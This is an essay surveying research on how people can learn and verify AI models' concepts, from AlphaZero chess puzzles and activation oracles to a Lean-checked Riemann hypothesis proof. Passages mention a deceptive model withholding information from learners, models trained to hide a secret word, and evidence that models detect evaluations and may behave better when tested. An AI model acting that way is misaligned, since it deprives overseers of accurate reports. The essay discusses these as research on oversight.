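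In another early puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that stops a black knight from advancing and prepares a push of the pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster could see the point of the queen move but described the pawn push as "not natural".

After the lesson, the same player found a bishop move that ties a black rook to the defence of a pawn before White starts to play on the other side of the board. In a puzzle with Black to move, the player also found a bishop move that stops White from advancing a pawn.

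All of these moves improve a piece's position or limit the opponent's options before anything dramatic happens. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what else the moves have in common. To describe the concept, they looked for statistical links to familiar ones and found links to having more space and to recapturing pieces. But their full map contained 29% of all possible links between concepts, so such a link is not very informative.

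Another concept involved giving up a pawn for more space and more active pieces. One player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed some of the ideas behind it. In a later puzzle, the player considered AlphaZero's pawn move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that seemed to keep the extra pawn. In AlphaZero's analysis, the rook is badly placed on its new square, and White keeps advancing. The researchers concluded that the player had not learned this concept.

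### Did the players learn AlphaZero's concepts?

All four players improved, but the numbers are tiny. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The published paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which seems to be a mistake, because this spread of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.32. Even at 0.32, a gain this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but the true standard error could well be higher.

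The new puzzles may also have been easier than the old ones. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, which prevents deliberate bias. But each test had only four puzzles per concept, so the two sets could differ a lot in difficulty by chance.

An even bigger problem is that players may have learned something more general than the concepts, namely that AlphaZero's answer is often a quiet, odd-looking move. Anyone would notice this after studying a dozen of its solutions, and could look for such moves in the next set. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* acknowledges this possibility but argues that players at this level already search for non-obvious ideas. Some of the players' comments suggest otherwise. One grandmaster chose a bishop sacrifice where AlphaZero made a modest pawn move, and afterwards called the choice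 "too emotional".

A control group could show whether the players improved by learning the concepts or by getting used to AlphaZero's style. This group would study AlphaZero's solutions to equally difficult puzzles unrelated to the concepts in the final test. If it improved just as much, getting used to the style would explain the gains. The researchers included this comparison when they taught concepts to networks, but neither version of the paper describes one for people. The 2025 version adds the exact counts, the results by concept and the discussion of priming.

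The scoring may have missed some of what the players learned, because in the final test they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. The researchers suspect that the players had learned the idea but trusted their older habits more, which would be a serious obstacle for oversight.

Some of the rejected moves may also have been reasonable. The researchers did not require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than every alternative, because that requirement would have left mostly short tactical puzzles. In one position, AlphaZero pushes a pawn to force a draw. A grandmaster objected that other moves also led to a draw with correct play and, at no risk, gave the opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero's training treated all drawing moves as equal, but a person playing against people has good reason to prefer the ones that give the opponent those chances. The disagreement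 comes from different goals, so teaching the player more of AlphaZero's concepts wouldn't remove it.

I think this evidence supports only the conclusion that top experts can probably learn something useful from a few hours with a model's examples. It is much less clear that they learned the particular concepts the researchers had extracted. Lomasov and colleagues also point out that the study used only standard chess positions, so it can't show whether what the players learned would still apply on shuffled boards.

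The trial also measured whether players could find AlphaZero's move, whereas an overseer would see the move and have to judge whether it was good. The players commented on AlphaZero's lines during the lesson and could usually follow them. But they knew AlphaZero was the stronger player, and none of the lines contained a deliberate mistake for them to catch.

### Teaching people where to look

The grandmasters had to work out each concept from four unlabelled examples. People can learn some categories much faster if someone points out what matters.

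Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females soon after they hatch, but the two look almost identical. Professional sexers examine a tiny bump inside each chick's vent and can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002) notes in *The art of chicken sexing* that, much like chess masters, they often claim to have no idea how they decide.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to work out the rule for telling male chicks from female ones. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each of 18 photographs. They compared the circled areas and noticed that the bump there was usually rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him sketches of the difference.

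They then gave the photographs to people with no experience. One group spent about a minute reading a single page that explained where to find the bump and compared the male shape to a ball or a watermelon. Another group took the test twice without instruction. Neither group learned which of their answers were right.

| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with a minute's instruction | 60.5% | 84% |
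| Novices without instruction | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | – |

The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the photographs, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This suggests that the novices learned from the page much of what the professionals were using, and not some other rule that happened to work.

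The novices had not become experts in a minute, since the test put the professionals at a disadvantage. The photographs showed mostly rare and difficult types, and the professionals were used to live chicks, whose bumps they could press to make the shape clearer. The two groups of novices also came from different universities and were not randomly assigned, but the difference between the groups is so large that this is unlikely to explain it.

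The professionals had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked their work, and none of them remembered seeing a simple diagram. They estimated that it took them about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and then years to learn the rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album showing rare types next to similar ones could speed up this learning. They make the same point about tanks. Most people who have seen military parades on television can't tell NATO tanks from Warsaw Pact ones, but in the paper's seven drawings, only the Warsaw Pact tanks have a turret with a completely rounded back.

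AlphaZero's concepts might be easier to teach with pairs of similar positions, where a concept applies in one and not in the other. The grandmasters saw good and bad moves in the same position, but no such pairs. The queen sacrifice would make a good pair, because it works with the pawn on h6 and fails without it. A set of these pairs would direct a player's attention to the pawn, as the page of instructions directed novices to the bump.

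This works only if someone can find the contrast. Male and female chicks turned out to differ in one visible shape, but a chess concept may depend on many features of the board at once, so there may be no simple rule to teach.

### Features that doctors learned from networks

Medical researchers have taught doctors to see features that a neural network found first. In Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023), a team trained a network to predict colon cancer patients' outcomes from images of their tissue, without specifying which features to use. The team then examined the network and found a feature that pathologists had not been using, clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat.

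A follow-up study, *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023), found that pathologists could learn to score this feature consistently. Their scores also helped predict outcomes in a separate group of patients. The researchers say more work is needed to understand the feature's biological meaning.

Ophthalmologists have learned to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which doctors previously couldn't do. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a neural network to discover which features of the retina differ between the sexes, then taught those features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or a group of non-experts. Afterwards they did much better, improving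 by 2.63 standard deviations.

These results are more convincing than the chess trial in one respect, because the researchers could compare the doctors' answers with the patients' actual sex or survival. A doctor who learned a mistaken feature from a network would therefore do badly. The grandmasters' answers counted as right only if they agreed with AlphaZero, so a player who learned one of its mistakes would get a higher score.

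However, the doctors learned individual visual features that researchers had already isolated. Recognising a feature is also easier than judging reasoning that depends on it. A pathologist can count clusters of tumour cells reliably without knowing why they matter, and so might not notice when a model relies on them in a case where they are misleading.

### Letting the model teach

In all these studies, researchers prepared the lesson in advance. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should teach its concepts in conversation. In *agentic interpretability*, the model tracks what the learner knows and finds confusing, and offers help without waiting for the learner to ask the right question. Meanwhile, the learner develops an understanding of how the model works.

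Their main example is an imaginary version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, then set puzzles just beyond the player's ability and answer questions about them. In their published paper, Schut and colleagues suggest a simpler version, where the player tries out moves and sees how AlphaZero would reply. Either version would have helped the grandmaster who rejected the pawn move because of a rook move, since they could have played the rook move and seen what happened.

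Kim and colleagues also propose a way to check that the learner has understood a concept. A concept can be written as a function that gives each case a value, such as "present" or "absent" for a chess position. After the lesson, the learner predicts the values for new cases, and the researchers compare these predictions with the model's values. If nobody can read those values from the model, researchers can test whether the learner gets better at a related task, such as winning chess games.

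Prediction is a stricter test than asking people whether they understand. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of language models that play the strategy game Diplomacy. Three experts read 54 hypotheses about the models' behaviour and said whether they could easily apply each one to new examples. They said yes for 90% of the hypotheses from groups of related features and 85% of those from single features. Most of the hypotheses therefore seemed clear to the experts, but people can misapply an idea even when they find it clear.

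Kim and colleagues imagine a model that teaches a person which answers it rates highly, and the person concludes that it rewards flowery language. Suppose the model instead gives high ratings to detailed answers, which are usually flowery too. The person would predict most of its ratings correctly but be wrong about plain, detailed answers. A test of the person's understanding needs to include plenty of these unusual cases to reveal the mistake.

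An overseer who can predict exactly which plans a model will prefer still has to decide whether those plans are good. For this, overseers need cases with answers that don't come from the model, as in the studies of doctors.

Kim and colleagues accept that their approach depends on the model being a cooperative teacher. A deceptive model could withhold information, so they recommend examining models' internals directly when the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two methods by altering a model's activations while questioning it, to see whether its explanations match what happens. Schut and colleagues' method has an advantage here because researchers select examples from the model's activations and don't have to rely on its explanations.

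An honest model may be a poor teacher too. Kim and colleagues compare it to a native speaker who uses grammar correctly but can't explain the rules. They hope a learner's questions would help both the learner and the model discover the concept, much as Biederman and Shiffrar found a rule that Carlson had never put into words.

Conversations are also hard to study, because every learner asks different questions. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human learners during development. This would cost less than using people, but Schut and colleagues warn that a concept one network can teach another may still be difficult for people. A language model might also already have the teacher's concept, which would make the lesson seem more effective than it was.

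No published trial appears to have tested agentic interpretability with people yet, and the examples in the proposal are hypothetical. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an online experiment on a related idea, in which people used reasoning written for users to check answers from the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers measured how often people judged an answer correctly and how often their feedback led the model to correct a mistake. They did not test whether people learned a concept they could apply to new cases.

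People also need some way to refer to a new concept when they discuss it. The grandmasters managed without names for the concepts because they could point to positions on a board, but most of what language models reason about can't be pointed to in this way.

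## Experiments on putting a model's concepts into words

People need words to discuss a language model's notion of a good answer, but familiar words may have the wrong meaning. Some researchers have taught models new words and then asked the models what those words mean. Others have trained models to describe activations in plain English.

### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues doubt that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself, and they think people should invent words for machine concepts. They would write "sentiment<sub>M</sub>" instead of "sentiment neuron". The M stands for "machine" and is a reminder that nobody has yet worked out how the machine's concept differs from the human one.

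A useful word is neither too specific, like a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, nor too general, like "thing". A description of a neural network can likewise be too detailed, like a complete list of its calculations, or not detailed enough, like a test score. Words also combine, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse", so a person with a word for a machine concept could ask a model for more of that concept, or for a mixture of it and something else.

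One objection to inventing new words is that people can explain a new idea by combining existing ones. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but say the descriptions could be too long to use in conversation. That is a good reason to want abbreviations, but ordinary language would still have to explain them. The researchers also admit that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. An English speaker can learn the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, which means something like cosiness in good company, because Dutch speakers can explain it and most people have felt it, but a machine's concept may come with no explanation and no shared experience.

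### How a model learns a new word

A language model represents each word, or part of a word, by an embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, by giving each word an embedding of its own:

1. They freeze the model, so that none of its existing weights or embeddings can change.
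2. They add a made-up word. Its embedding starts as a copy of the embedding for an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single".
3. They collect questions, each with one answer that shows the concept and one ordinary answer that doesn't. After each question they add "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap.
4. Training adjusts only the new embedding, making the answers that show the concept more likely and the ordinary ones less likely.
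5. They ask the model what the new word means. Its reply is a self-verbalization.
6. They put that description where the new word was and measure whether the model's answers change in the same way. They call this *plug-in evaluation*.

The training examples never explain the word, so it is surprising that the model can generate anything sensible about it. Since the rest of the model is frozen, the new word can only trigger behaviour the model was already capable of.

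The researchers tried seven concepts, with 2,100 training examples for each and 100 new questions for the test. They measured how much of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples each word or description closed:

share of gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (score of training examples − ordinary score)

Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, for example, and the training examples for "single-sentence answer" averaged 1.2. A word that brought the average down to 22 would close half the gap. A result above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the training examples.

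| Concept | Learned word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Incorrect answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The learned words work very well for everything except long answers. The 83% for long descriptions should be interpreted with more caution because Gemma did not write them. Gemma answered 12 questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one description. Gemini also received Gemma's answers to almost the same questions without the new word. The researchers suspect that Gemini may have based its description of "like" on how often the word appeared in Gemma's answers,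 rather than on anything Gemma had explained.

Single synonyms did much worse. The 39% is for the best synonym of each concept, which the researchers could identify only by testing them all. The synonym Gemma gave most often closed 25% of the gap on average.

Many of the synonyms also seem to come from the word each embedding was initialized with. The embedding for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The embedding for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". A model's account of a new word may therefore partly reflect the embedding's starting point rather than what the model learned from the examples.

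### The "lack" answer

In an informal experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word it had learned for single-sentence answers. The list included "absence", "no" and "lack". They then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma named three ingredients and added "Repeat." The average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence.

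The effect of "lack" carried over to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never learned the new word. Its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. But "record", another of Gemma's synonyms for the same concept, didn't change the length of Gemma's answers. Both models come from Google and may have learned from similar data, so the result doesn't show that "lack" would work on every language model.

The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*. These words reliably change a model's behaviour in the intended way, although people wouldn't expect them to. "Lack" is somewhat related to brevity, since a short answer lacks detail. But a person who learned only that the model's word meant "lack" would probably expect evasive or incomplete answers, and might never think of brevity. Similarly, asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer made it more flattering, and asking for a "tiny" one made it more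 often wrong.

Long descriptions can mislead people too. The description for incorrect answers told the model to be either enthusiastic and slightly confused or brief and unhelpful, and often to reply with one random word or a string of random characters. It closed 127% of the gap, more than the learned word did. A string of random characters is not a correct answer, so it makes sense that the description scored well. But someone who read it would expect gibberish and might not watch for fluent answers that are false.

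The researchers could recognise these problems because they had chosen all seven concepts and knew what the words were supposed to mean. They also taught Gemma a word for answers that Gemini would be more likely to write than a given reference answer, a concept with no everyday name. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used the learned word, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead. This shows that a new word can steer a model towards a concept that people would struggle to define. But if a model described such a concept as "lack", nobody would have a definition to check the description against.

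### Models that answer questions about activations

Neologism learning needs examples of a concept, so someone must already be able to pick them out. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) instead started with a model's activations and trained language models to answer questions about what they contain. An *activation oracle* is usually a copy of the model under study with some extra training. The researchers record activations from the original model, add them to the oracle's activations at a few placeholder positions, and ask a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?"

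The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions the original model had received, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text it had read. In the rest, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

The researchers tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. This is a good test because the word never appears in the text, so an oracle can't find it by working out what the model has just read.

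Earlier tests of such systems were much weaker. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined a test in which the describing model had to name, for example, the currency of a country mentioned in the text. A describer trained to read activations from Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time, and so was the same model without that training, given only the text and the question. With another model, the version that saw only the text did better. A describer could therefore do well on this test by recovering the original text from the activations and answering from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues also found that when a describer had knowledge that the original model lacked, it often answered from that knowledge.

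An overseer could easily mistake information stored in an oracle for information from the model it examines. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes tests of oracles for the Chinese Qwen3 models. The researchers asked an oracle what the original model was withholding about politically sensitive subjects such as Tiananmen Square. The oracle revealed censored information more readily when they gave it no activations. It had started as a copy of Qwen3, so it already contained the facts, and its extra training seems to have weakened its own censorship.

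### How often the oracles are wrong

The same researchers asked Qwen3 oracles about a model's reasoning in mathematics, physics and logic. An AI judge classified 49% of the answers as vague or generic. Vague answers are hard to refute, and an overseer may well read too much into them.

Another of their tests kept the words the same but varied the information the model was given. Some problems gave all the necessary information, such as the length and width of a swimming pool, and others gave only its area. The researchers found 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted solutions to both kinds of problem. The oracle received activations only from the fragment and was asked whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it reported missing information for 59% of the problems that were complete.

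The researchers also picked out moments when a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and asked an oracle why. About 10% of the answers were both correct and specific. After they removed the cases where another model could answer from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained. The oracles did better when they could choose from four possible explanations. An oracle was then right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the words at that point. That test had only 15 questions.

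Oracles that are often wrong would still be useful if people could tell which answers to trust. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little evidence. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared ways of measuring confidence with four oracles, which were right about a secret word between 17% and 65% of the time. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful information. In one pair of examples, an oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question 20 times and measuring how often the most common answer appeared worked much better. For the same pair, this method gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one.

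The most accurate method gave the oracle a list of 20 possible words and calculated the probability it assigned to each. On some oracles this more than doubled accuracy. The method would help an overseer who suspects one of several known problems, but it can't find a concept that nobody has thought of, because that concept won't be on the list.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes oracles that could no longer name a concept after further training on activations from a model that had learned it. The original oracle could still recover the concept from the same activations, and the researchers could still detect it in the middle layers of the failing oracles, which were usually confident in their wrong answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest but significant reductions in vague and invented answers from more carefully chosen training data.

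### Descriptions good enough to rebuild an activation

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and researchers rarely know everything that an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train a describer without such answers. The system has two parts, both based on the model under study. A *verbalizer* turns an activation into a few short pieces of English text, and a *reconstructor* learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original and adjusts the reconstructor to bring the two closer.

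They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and predicting the mean regardless of the text scores 0. The system scored 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models.

This measure doesn't require the text to make sense to people. In early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers therefore first train the verbalizer on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read a passage and imagined what a language model would be thinking about at the end of it. A penalty later discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from that style. This keeps the descriptions readable, but the verbalizer starts by imitating plausible guesses about a model's thoughts, which is uncomfortably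 close to what a human simulator does.

The descriptions can still be informative. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any. This suggested the model had learned to look for signs of a user's "real" native language. The researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

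They also checked descriptions by editing them. Claude was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to Claude's own activations. About half the time, Claude then ended the couplet with a rhyme that suited a mouse. This method is much like plug-in evaluation, but it uses an activation instead of a prompt.

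### True themes and invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizers also made false claims about the text the model was reading, at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat as training continued. The descriptions usually got the general theme right but could get details wrong. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The researchers advise readers to look for repeated themes and to confirm anything important by another method.

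Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a small, publicly downloadable verbalizer and reconstructor to test whether reconstruction can separate true details from false ones. Denamganaï compared each description with descriptions of other conversations, and the right one gave the closest reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. Another test changed a single claim in the description, for example by turning "trademark" into "copyright". The original description then gave the closer reconstruction only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure is an average over only 35 conversations, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the difference from 50% could be due to chance.

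These conditions favoured the original descriptions, because the judge was the verbalizer's own training partner and had access to the real activation. Rewording a description without changing its meaning did little damage, so the problem was not a private code between the two parts. A description with one wrong word is almost identical to the original, so a reconstructor is likely to treat the two similarly.

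Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a model to rebuild the original text from an activation, directly rewarding it for getting the gist, the details, and the names and numbers right. A separate model then answered questions using only the rebuilt text. For activations from Llama 3.1 8B, their method raised the gist score from 45% with the best earlier method to 59%, and the details score from 53% to 62%. As a side effect, at least half of the phrases were repetitions in 28% of the rebuilt texts, compared with under 1% before the rewards.

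Comparing two models may be easier than describing one. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's original activations from those of a version that had learned to keep a secret word. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models they tested. An overseer could use this method to find out what a round of training changed without knowing in advance what to look for.

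### What a successful check proves

Most of these checks concern facts that researchers can look up, such as a secret word or the subject of a text. Overseers also want to know what a model is trying to do, including whether it treats a situation as a test, since it might then behave better than usual. On 10 of 16 evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this in the descriptions for more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its written output. The signs became rarer when the researchers made the questions more realistic, and more common when they pushed the model's activations towards the idea of being tested.

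Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the descriptions track a real difference between tests and ordinary use, but object to calling it a belief about being tested. An activation that recorded only that a question looked artificial or had the format of a standard exam would respond to the same changes in the same way.

They explain the general problem with an imaginary description of an activation, in which the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might need only those words, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without making the reconstruction any worse. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would affect the score only if the new words changed the rebuilt activation. Yet the claim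 about what the model is deciding is the part an overseer would care about most.

Changing an activation and watching what the model does is a stronger test, because a false account of the activation's role should predict the wrong behaviour. But it can't distinguish between two accounts that predict the same behaviour, and it doesn't test how a person would understand either of them. In plug-in evaluation, only a language model reads the description. "Lack" does fairly well in this evaluation because Gemma and Gemini respond to it by writing less.

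Researchers could add human readers to the test by showing them a model's description of a new word along with pairs of answers, and asking which answer in each pair the word would produce. For "lack", one answer might be short and complete and the other long and evasive. If people chose the evasive one but the model wrote the short one, the description would have failed as an explanation, even if it scored well as an instruction. That failure would matter to an overseer who has to approve a plan based on what its description appears to mean, though not to someone who only wants shorter answers and can keep asking for "lack" answers.

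## Observations from mathematics and Go

Overseers can sometimes accept a model's reasoning even when nobody can describe it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Instead of a paper, he released about 17 million lines of Lean code, which a computer could check even though no person could follow it.

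This event and professional Go players' encounter with programs that beat them both involved experts who had plenty of time and good reasons to understand what the machine had done. Neither was designed as an experiment, so they can't isolate a cause as a controlled trial can.

### Checking the Riemann proof

The zeta function is a formula that encodes the prime numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call its trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros lie on a single line, the complex numbers with real part ½. If he was right, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), thousands of published results assume that he was.

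Alpöge's archive contained 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with almost no comments. A prose version drafted with Claude was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. Alpöge also admitted not having mastered large parts of the argument.

Lean has a small core program, the *kernel*, that compares every step of a proof with a fixed set of logical rules. Even so, "Lean accepted it" can mean less than it seems to. Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had explained how to interpret such claims about AI-written code in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. Buzzard's advice takes the form of four questions, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered all four within about a day:

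1. **Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?** Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's version, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same.
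4. **Does the proof exploit a fault in Lean?** Several checkers written by different people accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. They worked on an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

The last question matters because Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through. After these checks, the communities declared full confidence in the result. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and that an independent checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations the proof depends on.

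### The part that people had to read

Only the first question needs human judgement. Suppose a file defined the zeta function as equal to 1 everywhere. The function would have no zeros, so the statement that all its nontrivial zeros lie on Riemann's line would be true, and the kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof. If the definition of a nontrivial zero didn't exclude the trivial ones, the statement would be false, because −2 is a zero that isn't on the line. People therefore read Mathlib's definitions themselves.

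This was fairly easy because the Riemann hypothesis is short and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for a long time. It is harder when a formal proof is supposed to support a long written one. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn that a Lean certificate doesn't show that a statement means what its reader thinks it means.

OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, came with both a paper and Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found places where the two did not match. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, gives one of their examples, an estimate that requires four additional derivatives in the paper and five in the Lean version. The kernel could accept the Lean version even if the paper's version was wrong. As Torres (2026) points out in *No. 035*, the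 Riemann proof did not have this problem because there was no written version to compare it with.

The kernel checks every step of the proof, but for an overseer this is still outcome checking, because nobody has to understand the steps. Overseers need to understand the concepts in the theorem's *statement*, but not those that appear only in the proof. The kernel also won't accept a plausible mistake, as the small verifiers in prover–verifier training might. Ontology mismatch inside the proof therefore hardly matters any more for establishing that a theorem is true.

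This works only when someone can state exactly what they want. Nobody knows how to formally define what makes a business plan honest or a course of treatment wise. Programmers can formally specify some properties of software, but a program proved to compress files correctly might also send copies of them to a stranger, unless the specification rules that out.

### What nobody knew

Maier wrote two days after the announcement that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. People did know its outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, maps 14 components of the proof and also summarises the whole argument in three stages:

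1. The proof establishes an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. The limit is *x*<sup>1/2 + 9ε</sup>, where ε can be as small as one likes. It holds at every point *x* between *Y* and *Y*<sup>3/2</sup>, for values of *Y* as large as one likes.
2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would be incompatible with this limit, so there are none.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs any nontrivial zero on the left of the line with one on the right. There are therefore none on the left either.

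Mathematicians understand the second and third stages well. The first is more difficult. It uses a chain of about √*x* *theta lifts*, operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Maier explains that the argument comes from a method for a simpler setting, which uses polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. The ordinary integers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros, and the chain of lifts imitates them. Alpöge credits this idea to Claude.

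People invented theta lifts and most of the other tools in the proof. The proof may therefore combine familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way, like AlphaZero's queen move. But until someone explains why the limit in the first stage holds, nobody can rule out that the explanation needs a concept people don't have yet.

### Two weeks of explaining

According to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, volunteers first tried to shorten the code by deleting everything the final theorem didn't use. They could remove at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. They also found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, including a lot of established theory that wasn't yet in Mathlib. Much of the code was therefore existing human mathematics in an unfamiliar format.

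On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, released a complete rewrite that proves the same five theorems and passes the same kinds of checks. One edition has about 76,000 lines. The other, which Sernau's team wrote for people to read, has about 300,000 lines, plus documentation. Jay scales down the 250,000 pages of prose in proportion and estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages. The same calculation gives about 5,100 pages for the readable edition. The shortest version of a proof is evidently not the easiest to read, which is a reason for caution when researchers use length to measure how well a proof is organised.

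Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with help from several AI models, grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day. It replaces the hard part of the argument with 13 hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2 December 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves the central arithmetic bound unproved. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

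So far, people have mostly explained the parts that were already easiest to understand. But two weeks is a short time, and the code shrank by more than 99% in the first five days. This suggests the proof was unreadable at least partly because of how Alpöge and Claude first wrote it. The model that helped write the original was also useful in shortening it.

### Names that save work

One very unusual proof is weak evidence of how AI systems generally divide up their reasoning. Aryal compared Mathlib with 96 projects chosen at random from a library of AI-written mathematics that OpenAI released in October. The projects contain about 36,000 theorems.

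The main measure is based on repetition. Suppose a proof written out in full has 80 steps. A ten-step argument *A* appears three times, another ten-step argument *B* also appears three times, and the remaining 20 steps appear once. An author can name *A*, prove it once and cite it afterwards. This takes one step to introduce the name, ten for the proof and three for the citations, so 14 steps replace 30. Naming only *A* shortens the proof to 64 steps, and naming both shortens it to 48.

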